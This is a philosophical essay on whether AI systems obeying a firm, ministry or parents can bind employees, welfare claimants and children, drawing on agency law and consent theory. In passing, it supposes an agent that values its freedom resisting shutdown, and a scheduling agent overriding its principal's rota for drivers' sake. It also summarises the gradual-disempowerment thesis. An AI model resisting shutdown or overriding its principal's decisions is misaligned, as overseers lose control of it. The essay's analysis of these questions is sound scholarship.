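# Delegating to AI on behalf of people who never consented: employees, citizens, children and future generations

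## Delegation, principals and the people they bind

Delegation is giving another agent the power to make decisions that one would otherwise make oneself. Kings delegated to governors and landowners to stewards, and lawyers and philosophers have long argued over when a delegate's decisions bind anyone besides the person who appointed the delegate. The same question arises now that firms, governments and families delegate decisions to AI systems. An AI system's principal is the person or body on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it follows. An affected third party is anyone who did not make the delegation but whom a delegated decision binds or materially affects, such as an employee, a citizen, a child or someone born later.

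Much AI safety research is about whether an AI system will do what its principal wants. Whether the principal's wishes can bind everyone else is a separate question, studied mostly in political philosophy and law. The three invented cases that follow show who the principal is and who is bound by the principal's wishes.

A logistics firm gives an AI system the power to set shifts for 1,000 workers and to dismiss them. The firm, acting through its executives, is the principal. The system's decisions bind the workers, who had no part in buying it. A driver who objects can complain to a manager, go to a union if there is one, or sue. She can also resign, but she would lose wages until she found another job, and her next employer may use similar software.

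When a ministry gives an AI system the power to decide welfare claims, the principal is a public body, which itself acts for a government and under statutes. The decisions bind claimants, who can ask for a review, appeal to a tribunal, write to a member of parliament or vote against the government at the next election. But they can't take their claim to another ministry, so leaving means going without the money or moving to another country.

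Two parents delegate the daily teaching and guidance of their six-year-old to an AI system. It picks her books, answers her questions about death and God, and suggests what to do after a quarrel with a friend. The parents are the principal. The child can complain to them, sulk or refuse to do the exercises, but she can do little else, and she cannot leave for about another ten years.

### How much people already delegate

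Many real companies resemble the logistics firm, though most are milder cases. According to Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), which draws on a 2024 survey, 19% of employees in the EU report that a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one determines their working hours. In a Eurobarometer survey that the European Commission published in October 2026, 42% of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies surveyed used AI or "algorithmic management", meaning software that takes over part of a manager's job. Of those users, 36% applied it to monitoring performance and productivity, and 30% to logistics, planning and staff scheduling. But The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) also reports that companies described only 2% of decisions as fully automated,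 and that most users called their use limited and experimental.

American practice is closer to the invented firm. Stan (2026) recounts in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* that the OECD surveyed 6,047 firms in six countries in mid-2024, and 67% of the US firms used software to sanction poor performance, compared with 4% in the four European countries and 1% in Japan. Most of the tools were not AI, and a sanction need not be a dismissal. The figures are also more than two years old. But they do show that many US employers were using software in discipline before the current generation of AI systems arrived.

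The clearest recent example in government comes from New Zealand. The welfare agency's page *Modernising our processes* describes a 2026 bill that would let the agency automate more of its decisions from 1 July of that year. A fact sheet from its parent body, the Ministry of Social Development, defines an automated decision as one without substantial human involvement and lists stopping a client's benefit among the uses. Press reports collected in Ground News' *Proposed Law Could See Government Use AI to Make Decisions* describe a debate under urgency over systems that could cancel benefits when people respond too slowly to eligibility reviews. That headline overstates the role of AI, since the plan removes officials from some decisions but so far does not replace them with AI. The ministry's fact sheet limits the automation to simple rules-based decisions and excludes generative AI, and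 in a letter of July 2025 the ministry wrote that it did not use AI to decide benefits.

Britain has taken the opposite approach, using machine learning in the process and putting an official at the end. Since around 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions has used a model trained on past fraud to give a risk score to people who ask for an advance on their benefits. Staff then review the claims that score above a threshold, as the barristers' magazine Counsel describes. It is hard to tell from outside how much the official adds. Computer Weekly points out that a human in the loop does not guarantee meaningful human involvement. A manager who approves recommendations too quickly to consider them is still recorded as having made each decision. The same doubt applies to the 2% in the Eurobarometer survey.

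The use of AI to teach children at home is harder to measure, because families do not report who teaches their children. AI appeals to families because it can offer personal mentoring and educational support on a scale that human teachers cannot match, and it does not run out of patience.

### Authority and intent alignment

When the system tells a driver to start at five on Tuesday morning, does she have a duty to turn up? That depends on authority, which is a right to decide for others that gives them a duty to comply, or at least not to interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), revised in 2025, distinguishes three senses of the word that are often confused. A ruler may be justified in issuing and enforcing orders, even if nobody has a duty to obey them. A ruler may have the power to create duties, so that an optional act becomes obligatory because the ruler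 orders it. Or a ruler may have both, together with a right to rule that the subjects' duties protect.

On the usual view, a legitimate authority's orders give people "content-independent" reasons, meaning reasons that come from who gave the order rather than the merits of what it requires. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that such an order also shuts out some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh. How many it shuts out depends on the authority's scope. A manager's order might override an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. So even if the logistics system has authority over shifts, the driver does not necessarily have to take out a lorry with bad brakes.

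Authority in this sense also differs from de facto authority, which a body has when people generally obey it because enough of them think it has the right to rule. An AI scheduler could acquire something like de facto authority within a week, as soon as everyone checks the rota and turns up, whether or not it has that right.

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the researcher Paul Christiano supplied the standard account of what it means for an AI system to serve its principal. An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", a property now called intent alignment. It concerns motive, not skill. If A believes that H likes apples and buys apples, A is aligned even if H prefers oranges. An intent-aligned claims system can therefore reject a valid claim by mistake, and better knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.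 Christiano also sets aside the problem of working out the right thing to do.

The definition covers only A and H. Christiano narrowed it on purpose to pick out one engineering problem, so this isn't a defect, but it matters when people treat alignment as if it covered more. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano first explains intent alignment as an AI trying to do what "you" want, then as trying to do what "we" want, and gives as the bad case a system at cross purposes with humanity. The shift is harmless in conversation, but in the logistics firm "you" is the executive board, which may want quite different things from a rota than the drivers do.

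### Legal, beneficial, accepted, legitimate

Suppose the system dismisses a driver for slow deliveries. People who argue about whether that was all right are often answering different questions.

One question is whether the law allows the delegation, and the answer varies with place and date. In Britain, certain protections cover only solely automated decisions, so they don't apply when a supervisor meaningfully reviews the decision. A New Zealand bill can make an unlawful way of stopping a benefit lawful from one day to the next. Lawful systems can also treat people badly. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) note in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that software can satisfy data protection rules while setting unreasonable targets and unfair schedules. Someone might reply that a statute does change what a ministry may rightly do, because an elected parliament passed it.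 That may well be true, but it depends on what gives parliaments their right to decide, which statutes cannot establish.

Three-quarters of the companies in the Eurobarometer survey expected AI and algorithmic management to improve job quality. But employees subject to algorithmic management reported higher demands and generally more strain to Eurofound than other employees did. These findings do not flatly contradict each other, since the companies were making predictions, the employees were describing 2024, and a correlation does not show whether the software caused the strain. Even if the system makes fewer unfair dismissals than the old shift managers did, the question remains whether it has the right to dismiss anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes a parallel disagreement about states. Philip Pettit holds that a state can impose a just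 social order and still be illegitimate if it imposes that order in the wrong way. John Rawls held that just institutions are always legitimate, though legitimate ones may be unjust. Both treat justice and legitimacy as different properties, so a good outcome does not establish legitimacy without further argument.

Acceptance, by contrast, is a fact about what people believe, and social scientists following Max Weber often call it "legitimacy". Here, perceived legitimacy means whether the people affected believe that a decision-maker has the right to decide. Surveys can measure some of the attitudes behind it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), the European Union's summary of a survey from spring 2024, 78% of Europeans took a negative view of automatically firing workers, while 49% took a positive view of using digital technology to allocate tasks or manage schedules.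 The logistics system does both jobs, so people might be indifferent when it sets schedules and outraged when it fires someone. Silence is weak evidence of acceptance. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers who hear about a system shortly before its installation have no real influence over it, and people who expect to change nothing may not bother to object.

A decision-maker has normative legitimacy if it in fact has the right to decide. People can be wrong about this in either direction. Workers may accept a system that has no right to rule them, or reject one that does because they dislike computers. Some theorists think legitimacy depends more on people's beliefs than this suggests. David Beetham argued that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs. This requires more than people believing that the power is legitimate, but the standard is not wholly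 independent of them. On that view, the driver's convictions about fair dismissal would be part of the test, but asking her opinion of the software would not be enough.

### When institutions need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens when handovers like those above multiply. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI, without a sudden takeover. The paper argues that institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, by voting, striking or taking their custom elsewhere, and partly because institutions need people. Firms have to pay the workers they need, and those workers spend their wages at other firms, which compete for their money. A state that lives on taxes and fights with conscripts has reason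 to educate its population and keep it reasonably content, and its officials and soldiers can refuse orders. Even the harm from bad ideas was limited, because an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. As AI replaces people in work, government and culture, all three need people less, and wealth or power gained in one can help to weaken human influence in the others. The paper's existing example is states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

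Kulveit and colleagues write that societal systems can drift from human interests even if every AI system meets the goals set for it locally. David Duvenaud, a co-author, explained the mechanism in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, saying that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them. Duvenaud also admitted to having no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would fail to keep at least a small share of a machine economy's income. The thesis is a contested forecast, mainly about how much influence people have and whether they get what they want. The paper expressly leaves aside whether present institutions are just.

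The invented cases show an early and partial form of the change, though nobody at the logistics firm or the ministry set out to reduce human influence. The firm still needs its drivers, but it no longer needs the shift manager who might have changed the rota for a man with a sick daughter. The ministry no longer needs the clerk who might have phoned a claimant before stopping the payments.

Suppose, then, that every AI system does what its principal wants. The firm gets the rota it asked for, the ministry gets decisions that follow its policy, and the parents get the tutor they would have designed. The driver, the claimant and the child can then rule out the danger that the system is pursuing some purpose of its own, but they still do not know whether they have any duty to go along with it. The simplest argument that they do is that the principal already had the right to decide, and that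 this right passes to an obedient system.

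## Whether an AI that obeys its principal can bind others

Because the right is supposed to pass unchanged from the principal to the system, this can be called the transmission argument. Set out in full, it runs as follows:

1. The principal has a right to make the decision.
2. That right includes a right to delegate the decision.
3. The AI system does what the principal intends.
4. Delegation to AI preserves the conditions on which the principal's right rested.
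5. So the AI system's decision binds whoever the principal's own decision would have bound.

This view is appealing because the AI system needs no standing of its own. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) defends a similar view for people who want AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, to use websites for them. It argues that when someone exercises an entitlement through an authorised delegate, the delegate claims nothing new and is only the principal's means of using what she already has. The paper cites Hobbes and Locke, and gives the example of medical surrogates, who decide for patients too ill to decide for themselves. Anyone who blocks the surrogate blocks the patient's own authority. The agent must stay within the scope the user authorised and any limits that bind the user. A subscriber's agent may read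 the newspaper she pays for, but it may not collect the articles to train its maker's next model.

Neither example involves ruling anyone else. The subscriber uses a permission to read, and the surrogate's decisions bind the patient, who is the principal. The logistics firm's system decides for 1,000 people who are not its principals. This difference doesn't refute the argument, since principals sometimes hold power over other people and human deputies exercise it every day. When a shift manager's deputy posts the rota, nobody asks what gives the deputy a personal right to rule. But the argument relies heavily on premises 1, 2 and 4.

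### What alignment contributes

Intent alignment supports only premise 3. A system can be perfectly aligned with someone, such as a burglar, who has no right to what he wants.

Even premise 3 needs more than alignment, since an aligned system can still make mistakes. It might dismiss a driver delayed by roadworks when the board wanted to dismiss only those who were slow without good reason. A defender can answer that the board intended the system to apply the policy despite occasional errors, as it does with human managers. That is fair, but the driver's dismissal then rests on the board's decision to hand over the job, so the argument depends on premise 2 again.

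Research on when to delegate can have the same narrow focus. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when an imperfectly aligned system is good enough. Their principal maximises expected utility, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probability. She "values" an agent if, for every set of options A and every act a in that set,

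E[u(B(A))] ≥ E[u(a)],

where the expectation E uses her own beliefs, u is her utility function and B(A) is the act that the agent would choose. In one example she thinks two states of the world equally likely and must choose between two bets, each of which wins 1 in one state and loses 1 in the other. Choosing alone, she expects 0. The agent leans towards the truth in both states and always picks the winning bet, so by delegating she expects 1. Herrmann and colleagues prove that trusting an agent with every problem requires near-perfect alignment. Handing over one type of problem can still pay when the agent's values differ from hers, if it knows more or can do more.

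The utility function is always the principal's. If every gain of 1 for the firm meant a loss of 2 for a driver, the calculation would give the same result unless the firm cared about the driver. That is acceptable in a theory of prudent delegation, but whether a delegation is prudent is a separate question from whether the firm has a right to make it. A firm may also have every right to delegate foolishly.

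### Powers that do not pass on

Nobody can transfer a power they lack. The firm has no right to decide whom its drivers marry, so it cannot give that right to an AI system. More realistic disputes are about scope. A power to set a driver's working hours does not obviously include a power to track her sleep to improve the rota. If the firm's right over her job amounts to a power to end her contract, the system gains only that power and no general right to her obedience. Constitutions limit what a ministry may decide, and parents' powers shrink as children grow, so in all three cases the right that might pass to the system is already limited.

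Some people who are entrusted with a decision may not delegate it. A juror, for example, can't send a friend instead, however clever. When the decision-maker is already someone's delegate, the common law presumes that they can't delegate further, under the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* ("a delegate cannot delegate"). The legal scholar Noam Kolt describes two usual exceptions in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). An agent may appoint a subagent if it has reason to believe, from something the principal has said or done, that the principal consents. It may also do so in an emergency, when it can't reach the principal and has to protect the principal's interests.

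Almost everyone who buys an AI system for an institution is a delegate already. Executives act for a board, and officials act under a statute. So the exception that matters most is consent from higher up, which may be easy to get. New Zealand's bill would give the welfare agency wider permission to automate, and a board can approve a purchase in ten minutes. Neither step involves asking the claimants or the drivers. The rule against subdelegation protects whoever granted the power from seeing it end up with a stranger, and that person can waive the protection. It was never designed for the people on whom the delegate uses the power. (A claimant who votes did have some part in choosing the parliament, which is a different argument and depends on what elections can authorise.)

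AI agents can also extend the chain of delegation by starting other AI agents, or hiring people, to do parts of a task. Kolt asks whether these subagents should report only to the system that appointed them or also to the human principal. He finds that agency law offers some guidance but no full answer.

Trustees, company directors and guardians are fiduciaries, which means they hold their powers for someone else's benefit. Tamar Frankel, a scholar of fiduciary law whom Kolt quotes, observed that fiduciaries may not use their powers for every purpose those powers make possible. For example, a trustee who controls a family's money could spend it on racehorses but isn't allowed to. A trustee with several beneficiaries may also have to treat them impartially.

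This makes the fiduciary's wishes a poor target for an obedient AI. If a trustee wants to favour his nephew with an improper payment, a perfectly intent-aligned assistant will help him make it, and the payment will be as much a breach of trust as if he had made it himself. The law also requires fiduciaries to make some decisions themselves. England's Trustee Act 2000 lets the trustees of a private trust authorise agents to do much of their work, including investment, but not to decide whether or how to distribute the trust's assets.

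This way of thinking helps the child most, because a guardian's powers exist for her sake. It helps the drivers less, because directors owe their duties mainly to the company. Directors may have to consider the staff, but their power to dismiss drivers does not exist for the drivers' benefit.

### Conditions that may not survive the handover

Even if everyone up the chain has agreed, the firm's right may have depended on conditions that nobody wrote down because a human manager met them automatically.

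Some decisions may require the personal judgment of whoever holds the authority to make them. A rough test is whether the holder could have passed the decision to any other competent person. Setting shifts doesn't require the holder's own judgment, since firms often hand rotas to deputies. Dismissal is a harder case, because the firm may owe a driver a hearing from someone who can understand an excuse that the policy did not foresee. A capable AI system may well understand it, and listen more patiently than a tired manager would. Someone who still objects would have to argue that the firm owes her a human being's attention even if the AI listens just as well. That is harder to argue for, though many people believe it.

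The principal can answer for an AI system, but answerability in agency law also depends on the agent facing penalties of its own. A human agent who exceeds her authority may have to pay damages, and may lose her reputation or even her liberty. Kolt points out that fines and prison would not obviously deter a system that does not value money or freedom. Training it to value them could backfire, since an agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. Responsibility therefore falls on the principal, who may understand the decision poorly because the system works too fast for anyone to follow. When a manager made the decision, the driver could ask him why, and he had to give some answer. If the board can say only that the system gave her a low score, she knows who is responsible but not why the system scored her that way.

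As for removability, a firm can sack a bad shift manager, and voters can throw out a government. An AI system seems easier to remove than either, since the firm need only cancel a subscription, provided someone still knows how to build a rota for 1,000 drivers. Someone will know how a month after the handover, but that knowledge may be gone after ten years. Premise 4 could therefore be true at first and become false later, even if the software doesn't change.

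Exercising power also used to take effort. The rule about slow deliveries may have been tolerable because a manager had time to discipline only a few drivers a month, but an AI system can enforce it against every driver every day. As Kolt notes, agency law has long recognised that delegation lets an enterprise grow and so expose the public to more risk.

None of these conditions has to fail. Most of them probably hold if the firm keeps a manager with the time, knowledge and power to reverse a dismissal. But checking whether they hold requires inspecting the firm, because no test of the AI system alone could show it.

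### Third parties in law and in computer science

Lawyers have worried for centuries about the third parties an agent deals with. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) contrast the three parties of agency law (principal, agent and third party) with the standard picture in computer science, which has only the agent and the programmer or user who gives it an objective. They write that work on alignment has concentrated on the relationship between a model's provider and its user. Kolt similarly criticizes "single-single" alignment, which aligns one AI system with one person. An agent could run an online business just as its owner wishes and still charge unfair prices or buy goods that seriously damage the environment.

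Agency law gives the third party several protections. If an agent discloses its principal and has authority to make a deal, the contract binds the principal and the third party, and the agent is not a party to it. If the agent hides the principal, the third party can treat the agent as the contracting party and sue it. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company that lets someone use the title of vice-president may have to honour a contract that the person had no permission to sign. An agent also implicitly guarantees that it has authority, so a third party who loses money because the agent had none can sue the agent. Riedl and Desai want developers to apply part of this to AI agents by training them to disclose whom they work for.

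Most of these rules hold the principal to the deals its agent makes. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential American summary of the law, which defines an agent as having power to affect "the principal's legal relations". The paper also describes how Air Canada, the principal, was held liable to a customer after its customer service software promised a price that the airline did not want to offer.

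In agency law, the third party is usually a buyer or seller who agreed to the deal and could have refused it. A driver has at least signed an employment contract, but a benefits claimant has made no agreement with the ministry, and a six-year-old is too young to make one with anyone. Agency law covers how a principal passes a power to an agent, but it doesn't create a power over people who never dealt with either.

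Strictly speaking, an AI system is not a legal agent, because that relationship requires the agent's own agreement. One could instead call the system a tool, much as Pattison and colleagues compare a user's agent to a browser, in which case the firm makes every decision itself and delegates nothing. This is plausible when the system applies a fixed rule, such as issuing a warning after three late deliveries. It is much less plausible when the system works out for itself what counts as a good excuse, because nobody at the firm made the decision that is supposed to bind the driver.

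Developers and researchers often mention third parties but rarely describe how those people could object. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents on AI agents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest were items such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded how much a reader could find out from each.

| What the document describes | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
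|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Limits of the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| A way to undo or repair an action's effects | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action and get a review or remedy | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

The row on repair adds up to 62 because the category did not apply to one document. The only document with a clear way to challenge an action was about designing contestable AI in general and did not describe a working agent. Shi and DiFranzo did not count notice to third parties separately, but they observe that a description of an agent can mention its effects on customers or coworkers and omit how those people would learn of them. A passenger who doesn't know that an agent cancelled their booking can hardly complain about the agent.

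These figures don't measure how many agents in use lack an appeal route. One person did the coding, the sample deliberately favoured documents rich in technical detail, and companies may have controls they don't publish. A paper on how well an agent handles airline bookings is also unlikely to describe how the airline handles complaints. Still, the wide gap of 30 against 1 suggests that people who build and study agents mostly treat objections from outsiders as someone else's responsibility.

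### Widening alignment

A defender of alignment can reply that these objections apply to a needlessly narrow version of it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Iason Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) describes alignment as a relationship among four parties: the AI assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense, whether the user over society or society over the user. On this account, a scheduling system that exhausts the drivers to give the board everything it wants is misaligned, even if it follows its instructions faithfully.

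In January 2026, Anthropic published rules for its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues. *Claude's Constitution* reserves the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. For third parties, Claude should give weight to their interests. Claude should basically never lie to anyone it interacts with, and it should avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request. It should also respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview", but the rules leave open how much of a driver's life falls within her employer's purview.

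OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. The first of the five core values listed in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* is faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the other values include harm minimisation, which covers the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and "care", which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents both state what the developer is aiming for, and Anthropic admits that training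 may fall short of it.

Wider alignment would protect third parties better, but it makes the transmission argument harder to sustain. Riedl and Desai conclude from agency law that an AI agent should be loyal to its principal except where loyalty would break the law. They imagine a shopping agent, told to find a phonograph for under $500, that passes over the cheapest seller because another has promised to help end animal cruelty. Many people would find that admirable, but a human agent who did it would breach the duty of loyalty. Suppose that the scheduling system, to help the drivers, departs from the board's rota and moves an early shift from a man with a new baby to a woman without one. The board did not make that decision. If the system's priorities came from its developer, the decision would have to rest on the developer's right over her, and the developer has no such right. The further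 a system departs from its principal's wishes for other people's sake, the less it can rely on premise 3. The board could restore the premise by telling the system to be considerate, but then the drivers would be protected only as long as the board wanted them to be.

Even a system that weighed everyone's interests perfectly would not have their permission. Suppose a woman repaints her neighbour's front door while he is away. Even if he loves the colour and is better off, he did not authorise the change. People whose permission is required can attach conditions, refuse or change their minds. If a system only protects their interests, they depend on what its makers and owners think those interests are. Under Anthropic's definitions, if a firm used Claude to set its shifts, the firm's order would count as an instruction, while an objection from a driver who was not a user would count as evidence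 about her interests.

Many decisions need no permission from the people they affect. A bakery may cut its prices without asking the competitor it will ruin, even if an AI system sets the prices. The decision-maker may owe people who are merely affected only a fair weighing of their interests. But a rota is meant to settle what the driver has to do, and a fair weighing of interests does not by itself explain why she has to do it. An agent could handle conflicts among several principals by getting consent from all of them, but Kolt considers this highly impractical when they number in the thousands or millions. Some philosophers think that good enough results can take the place of consent. Others think that people can consent without signing anything, as the driver might by continuing to turn up for work.

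## Staying in a job or a country as tacit consent

Tacit consent is real consent that someone gives through conduct, such as staying, instead of words. John Locke made the idea famous in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He held that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can put them under a government. Since hardly anyone swears allegiance, he had to explain why governments can bind everybody else. He argued that anyone who has possessions in a country, or enjoys any part of it, tacitly agrees to obey its laws. Owning land there counts, and so does lodging for a week, travelling freely on the highway, or even just being in the country.

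For Locke, the duty created by tacit consent lasts only while a person enjoys the benefits that gave rise to it. A landowner who sells his land is therefore free to join another country, whereas someone who has expressly joined a society generally remains its subject for good. A foreigner can live under a government all his life and owe it obedience without becoming a member, much as a guest in another family's house has to follow its rules. Similarly, on Locke's view, the driver at the logistics firm would have to follow the rota while she takes the firm's wages, but would owe it nothing after she quit. The six-year-old cannot consent in this way, because Locke left children under their father's authority until they reach the age of discretion. He also denied that a father's consent binds his grown son. Jefferson and Madison later argued over whether new generations assent to the laws they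 inherit.

David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that staying can show consent only if a person thinks the matter depends on his choice, and most people think they owe allegiance by birth. Many also have no free choice to leave, such as a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he left it, and who cannot be said to consent to the captain's rule by staying. Hume still thought consent was the best foundation a government could have, but one that had very seldom existed. The truest tacit consent he could find was that of a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws.

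Someone who applies for a driving job after reading that an AI system sets the shifts is close to Hume's foreigner, who knows a country's laws before settling there. A driver who has been at the firm for fifteen years when the system arrives is more like Hume's man who was carried onto a ship asleep, although she would lose some months' wages if she quit, not her life.

### When silence counts

The philosopher A. John Simmons worked out what silence has to be like to count as consent in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). At the end of a board meeting, the chairman announces that next week's compulsory meeting will be on Tuesday at eight, not on Thursday as usual, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. The members have consented, and they now have a duty to attend on Tuesday. Simmons gives five conditions for this:

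1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the people concerned are aware of this.
2. They have a reasonable period in which to object, and they know how to do it.
3. They know when that period ends.
4. The way of objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for them.

If the chairman required members to cut off an arm in order to object, their silence would not show consent. Simmons thinks the same would be true if they could object only by resigning and forfeiting their company benefits. But a member who keeps quiet because the chairman makes him nervous has still consented.

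Some laws treat silence as consent, as in this boardroom. Under the South Dakota Codified Laws, a director who is present when a board acts is taken to have assented unless she objects promptly to the meeting, has her dissent or abstention entered in the minutes, or gives written notice to whoever is presiding. European data protection law is stricter and requires "a clear affirmative act" for consent to the use of personal data, as Pistilli and Trevelin explain in *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), although organisations can often use data on other legal grounds.

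Suppose the firm tells its drivers in a message that an AI system will set all shifts from 1 March. A driver who reads it has no reason to think that her agreement is in question, so her silence already fails the test. She also has no period for objecting and nobody to object to. The firm could fix these problems by asking for the drivers' agreement, giving them six weeks to object and naming someone to write to.

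The consequences of objecting are harder to put right. If the driver can refuse only by resigning, her case matches Simmons's own example of silence that does not show consent. If she can object and keep her job, whether her silence shows consent depends largely on what happens to people who object. In *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023) asked 15 people from 10 organisations to imagine that their employer had introduced an app that monitored their wellbeing through their work devices and a wearable sensor. Using it was voluntary, but managers encouraged it. Several participants described consent at work as "tacit" or "expected". When the researchers proposed a meeting at which workers could raise concerns with their manager, a participant with experience as a union organiser compared it to "outing yourself as someone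 with concerns". Another thought that warehouse workers had probably agreed in writing to wear tracking bands, but only because those who refused would not work there.

The sample was small, and the participants worked in fields such as technology, consulting and research, not as lorry drivers. One thought it would be fine to offer the app to all employees alike. Still, an optional app ought to be an easy case for consent. If people feel unable to refuse one, they will probably find it harder to refuse a compulsory rota.

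The welfare claimant is worse off on every condition. She may not even know that software decided her claim. In medicine, *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) argues that ordinary informed consent already gives patients a right to know that an AI agent is analysing their data, and to refuse it or seek human review. The paper is about sub-Saharan Africa, where people sometimes reach such systems by phone with no built-in disclosure. It warns that notice is of little use to people who don't understand what the system does. Even with proper notice, a welfare claimant could refuse an automated decision only by going without the money.

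The ministry could meet Simmons's conditions by writing to the claimant in advance and giving her a deadline to tick a box if she wanted an official to decide. Ticking it must not reduce her payment or make her wait much longer. If she then left the box empty, she would have consented. But the ministry would need enough officials for everyone who ticked it, and it automated partly to need fewer. The ministry might reply that it never relied on her consent, because its authority comes from parliament. That may be true, but it gives up the claim that she tacitly consented.

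### What the driver agreed to

Unlike someone who has only stayed in the country where she was born, the driver signed a contract to take instructions during working hours in return for wages, which is express consent to being managed. Employees also accept that their managers will change. When the old shift manager retired, nobody asked the drivers to approve his successor, and the firm can say that the AI system is just the next manager.

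Some evidence suggests that workers do not always mind whether their manager is an AI or a human. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2024 field experiment on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, which found no significant differences between AI and human managers in workers' performance, motivation, sense of fairness or future commitment. But *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025) reports that while some workers appreciate the apparent objectivity of management software, many feel less in control. Neither finding shows what the driver agreed to. Simmons distinguishes consent as an attitude of approval from consent as an act, and only the act creates duties. Liking the new rota therefore does not count as agreeing to it, and a driver who hates it may still have agreed.

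It matters whether the employee agreed to be managed by a human or the firm simply happened to use human managers. In her Tanner Lectures, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes how workshop masters before the Industrial Revolution worked beside their journeymen, and so could not impose a pace they would not have endured themselves. This limit disappeared when factory owners no longer did the same work as their employees. Similarly, a shift manager who used to drive the routes knows what a week of four o'clock starts is like, while the AI system never works those shifts. The driver can reasonably say that she accepted open-ended instructions because of the sort of person who would be giving them, but the firm can reasonably answer that it never promised her that sort of person.

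The contract probably covers the change if the new rotas look much like the old ones. It is much harder to argue that the contract covers shifts that the system rearranges every few hours. No human manager had time to make changes that often, and no driver had reason to expect them when she signed.

### The right to leave

Defenders of both states and firms argue that people who don't like the terms can leave. Simmons considers whether a state could make this argument work by offering everyone a formal choice. In Plato's *Crito*, the Laws of Athens claim to do so, since any Athenian who comes of age and dislikes the city may take his property and leave. Joseph Tussman, a modern consent theorist, argued that such a choice would be voluntary even though emigration is unpleasant. Simmons doubts it, because what most people value above all is their home, family and friends, which they can't take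 with them, so leaving would be too much to ask even if the state paid for the journey.

The argument that people consent by not leaving is stronger for firms than for states, because a driver who changes employers can usually keep her house and her friends. But she needs another employer to go to. Simmons also objects that nobody can avoid living in some state or other, and that all states make the same core demands. Drivers would be in a similar position if every haulage firm bought the same scheduling software, but that hasn't happened yet. The Eurobarometer figures imply that only about one company in eight used AI or algorithmic management for logistics, planning and scheduling, so most European drivers who want a person to set their shifts can probably still find a firm where one does.

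As more firms adopt the same system, though, an employment contract becomes weaker evidence of consent to it. A driver at the first firm to install the system can refuse it by taking a job across town. Once every other firm has installed it, a driver with an identical contract no longer has that option, even if her own employer has done nothing to trap her. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), which is about states, describes the apparent consent of people who lack the practical capacity to understand and shape their arrangements as "produced by the absence of alternatives".

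Stephen Puryear rejects this line of thought in *Consent by Residence* (2019). He borrows Locke's example of a man who wakes in a locked room with a friend he has longed to see. The man stays willingly, although he could not have left. Puryear's test is whether people want to stay, and he guesses that fewer than one in ten Americans would rather be elsewhere. By this test, a driver who enjoys her job stays voluntarily even if every other firm uses the same software, but a driver who stays only because she can't afford to leave does not.

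The man stays voluntarily, as Puryear says, but he stays for his friend's company, and it doesn't follow that he agreed to the lock. A driver may likewise love her work and hate the scheduler. Puryear needs some rule under which her staying counts as agreement. He describes a sign at a port terminal in Barbados which told visitors that by entering they consented to a search, and a host who announces that guests who stay past ten will help pay for the cleaning. These work because the port and the host already have the right to set terms on their own premises. A guest at someone else's party could not impose the same rule. The logistics firm has some right of this kind because it owns the depot, but only within the limits of the contract it has already signed. The ministry's position is weaker because the claimant is entitled to the benefits by statute.

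The claimant also fails Puryear's test. Puryear contrasts people who find staying attractive in itself with someone who climbs a tree to escape a flood. Most people claim benefits for much the same reason as the person climbing the tree.

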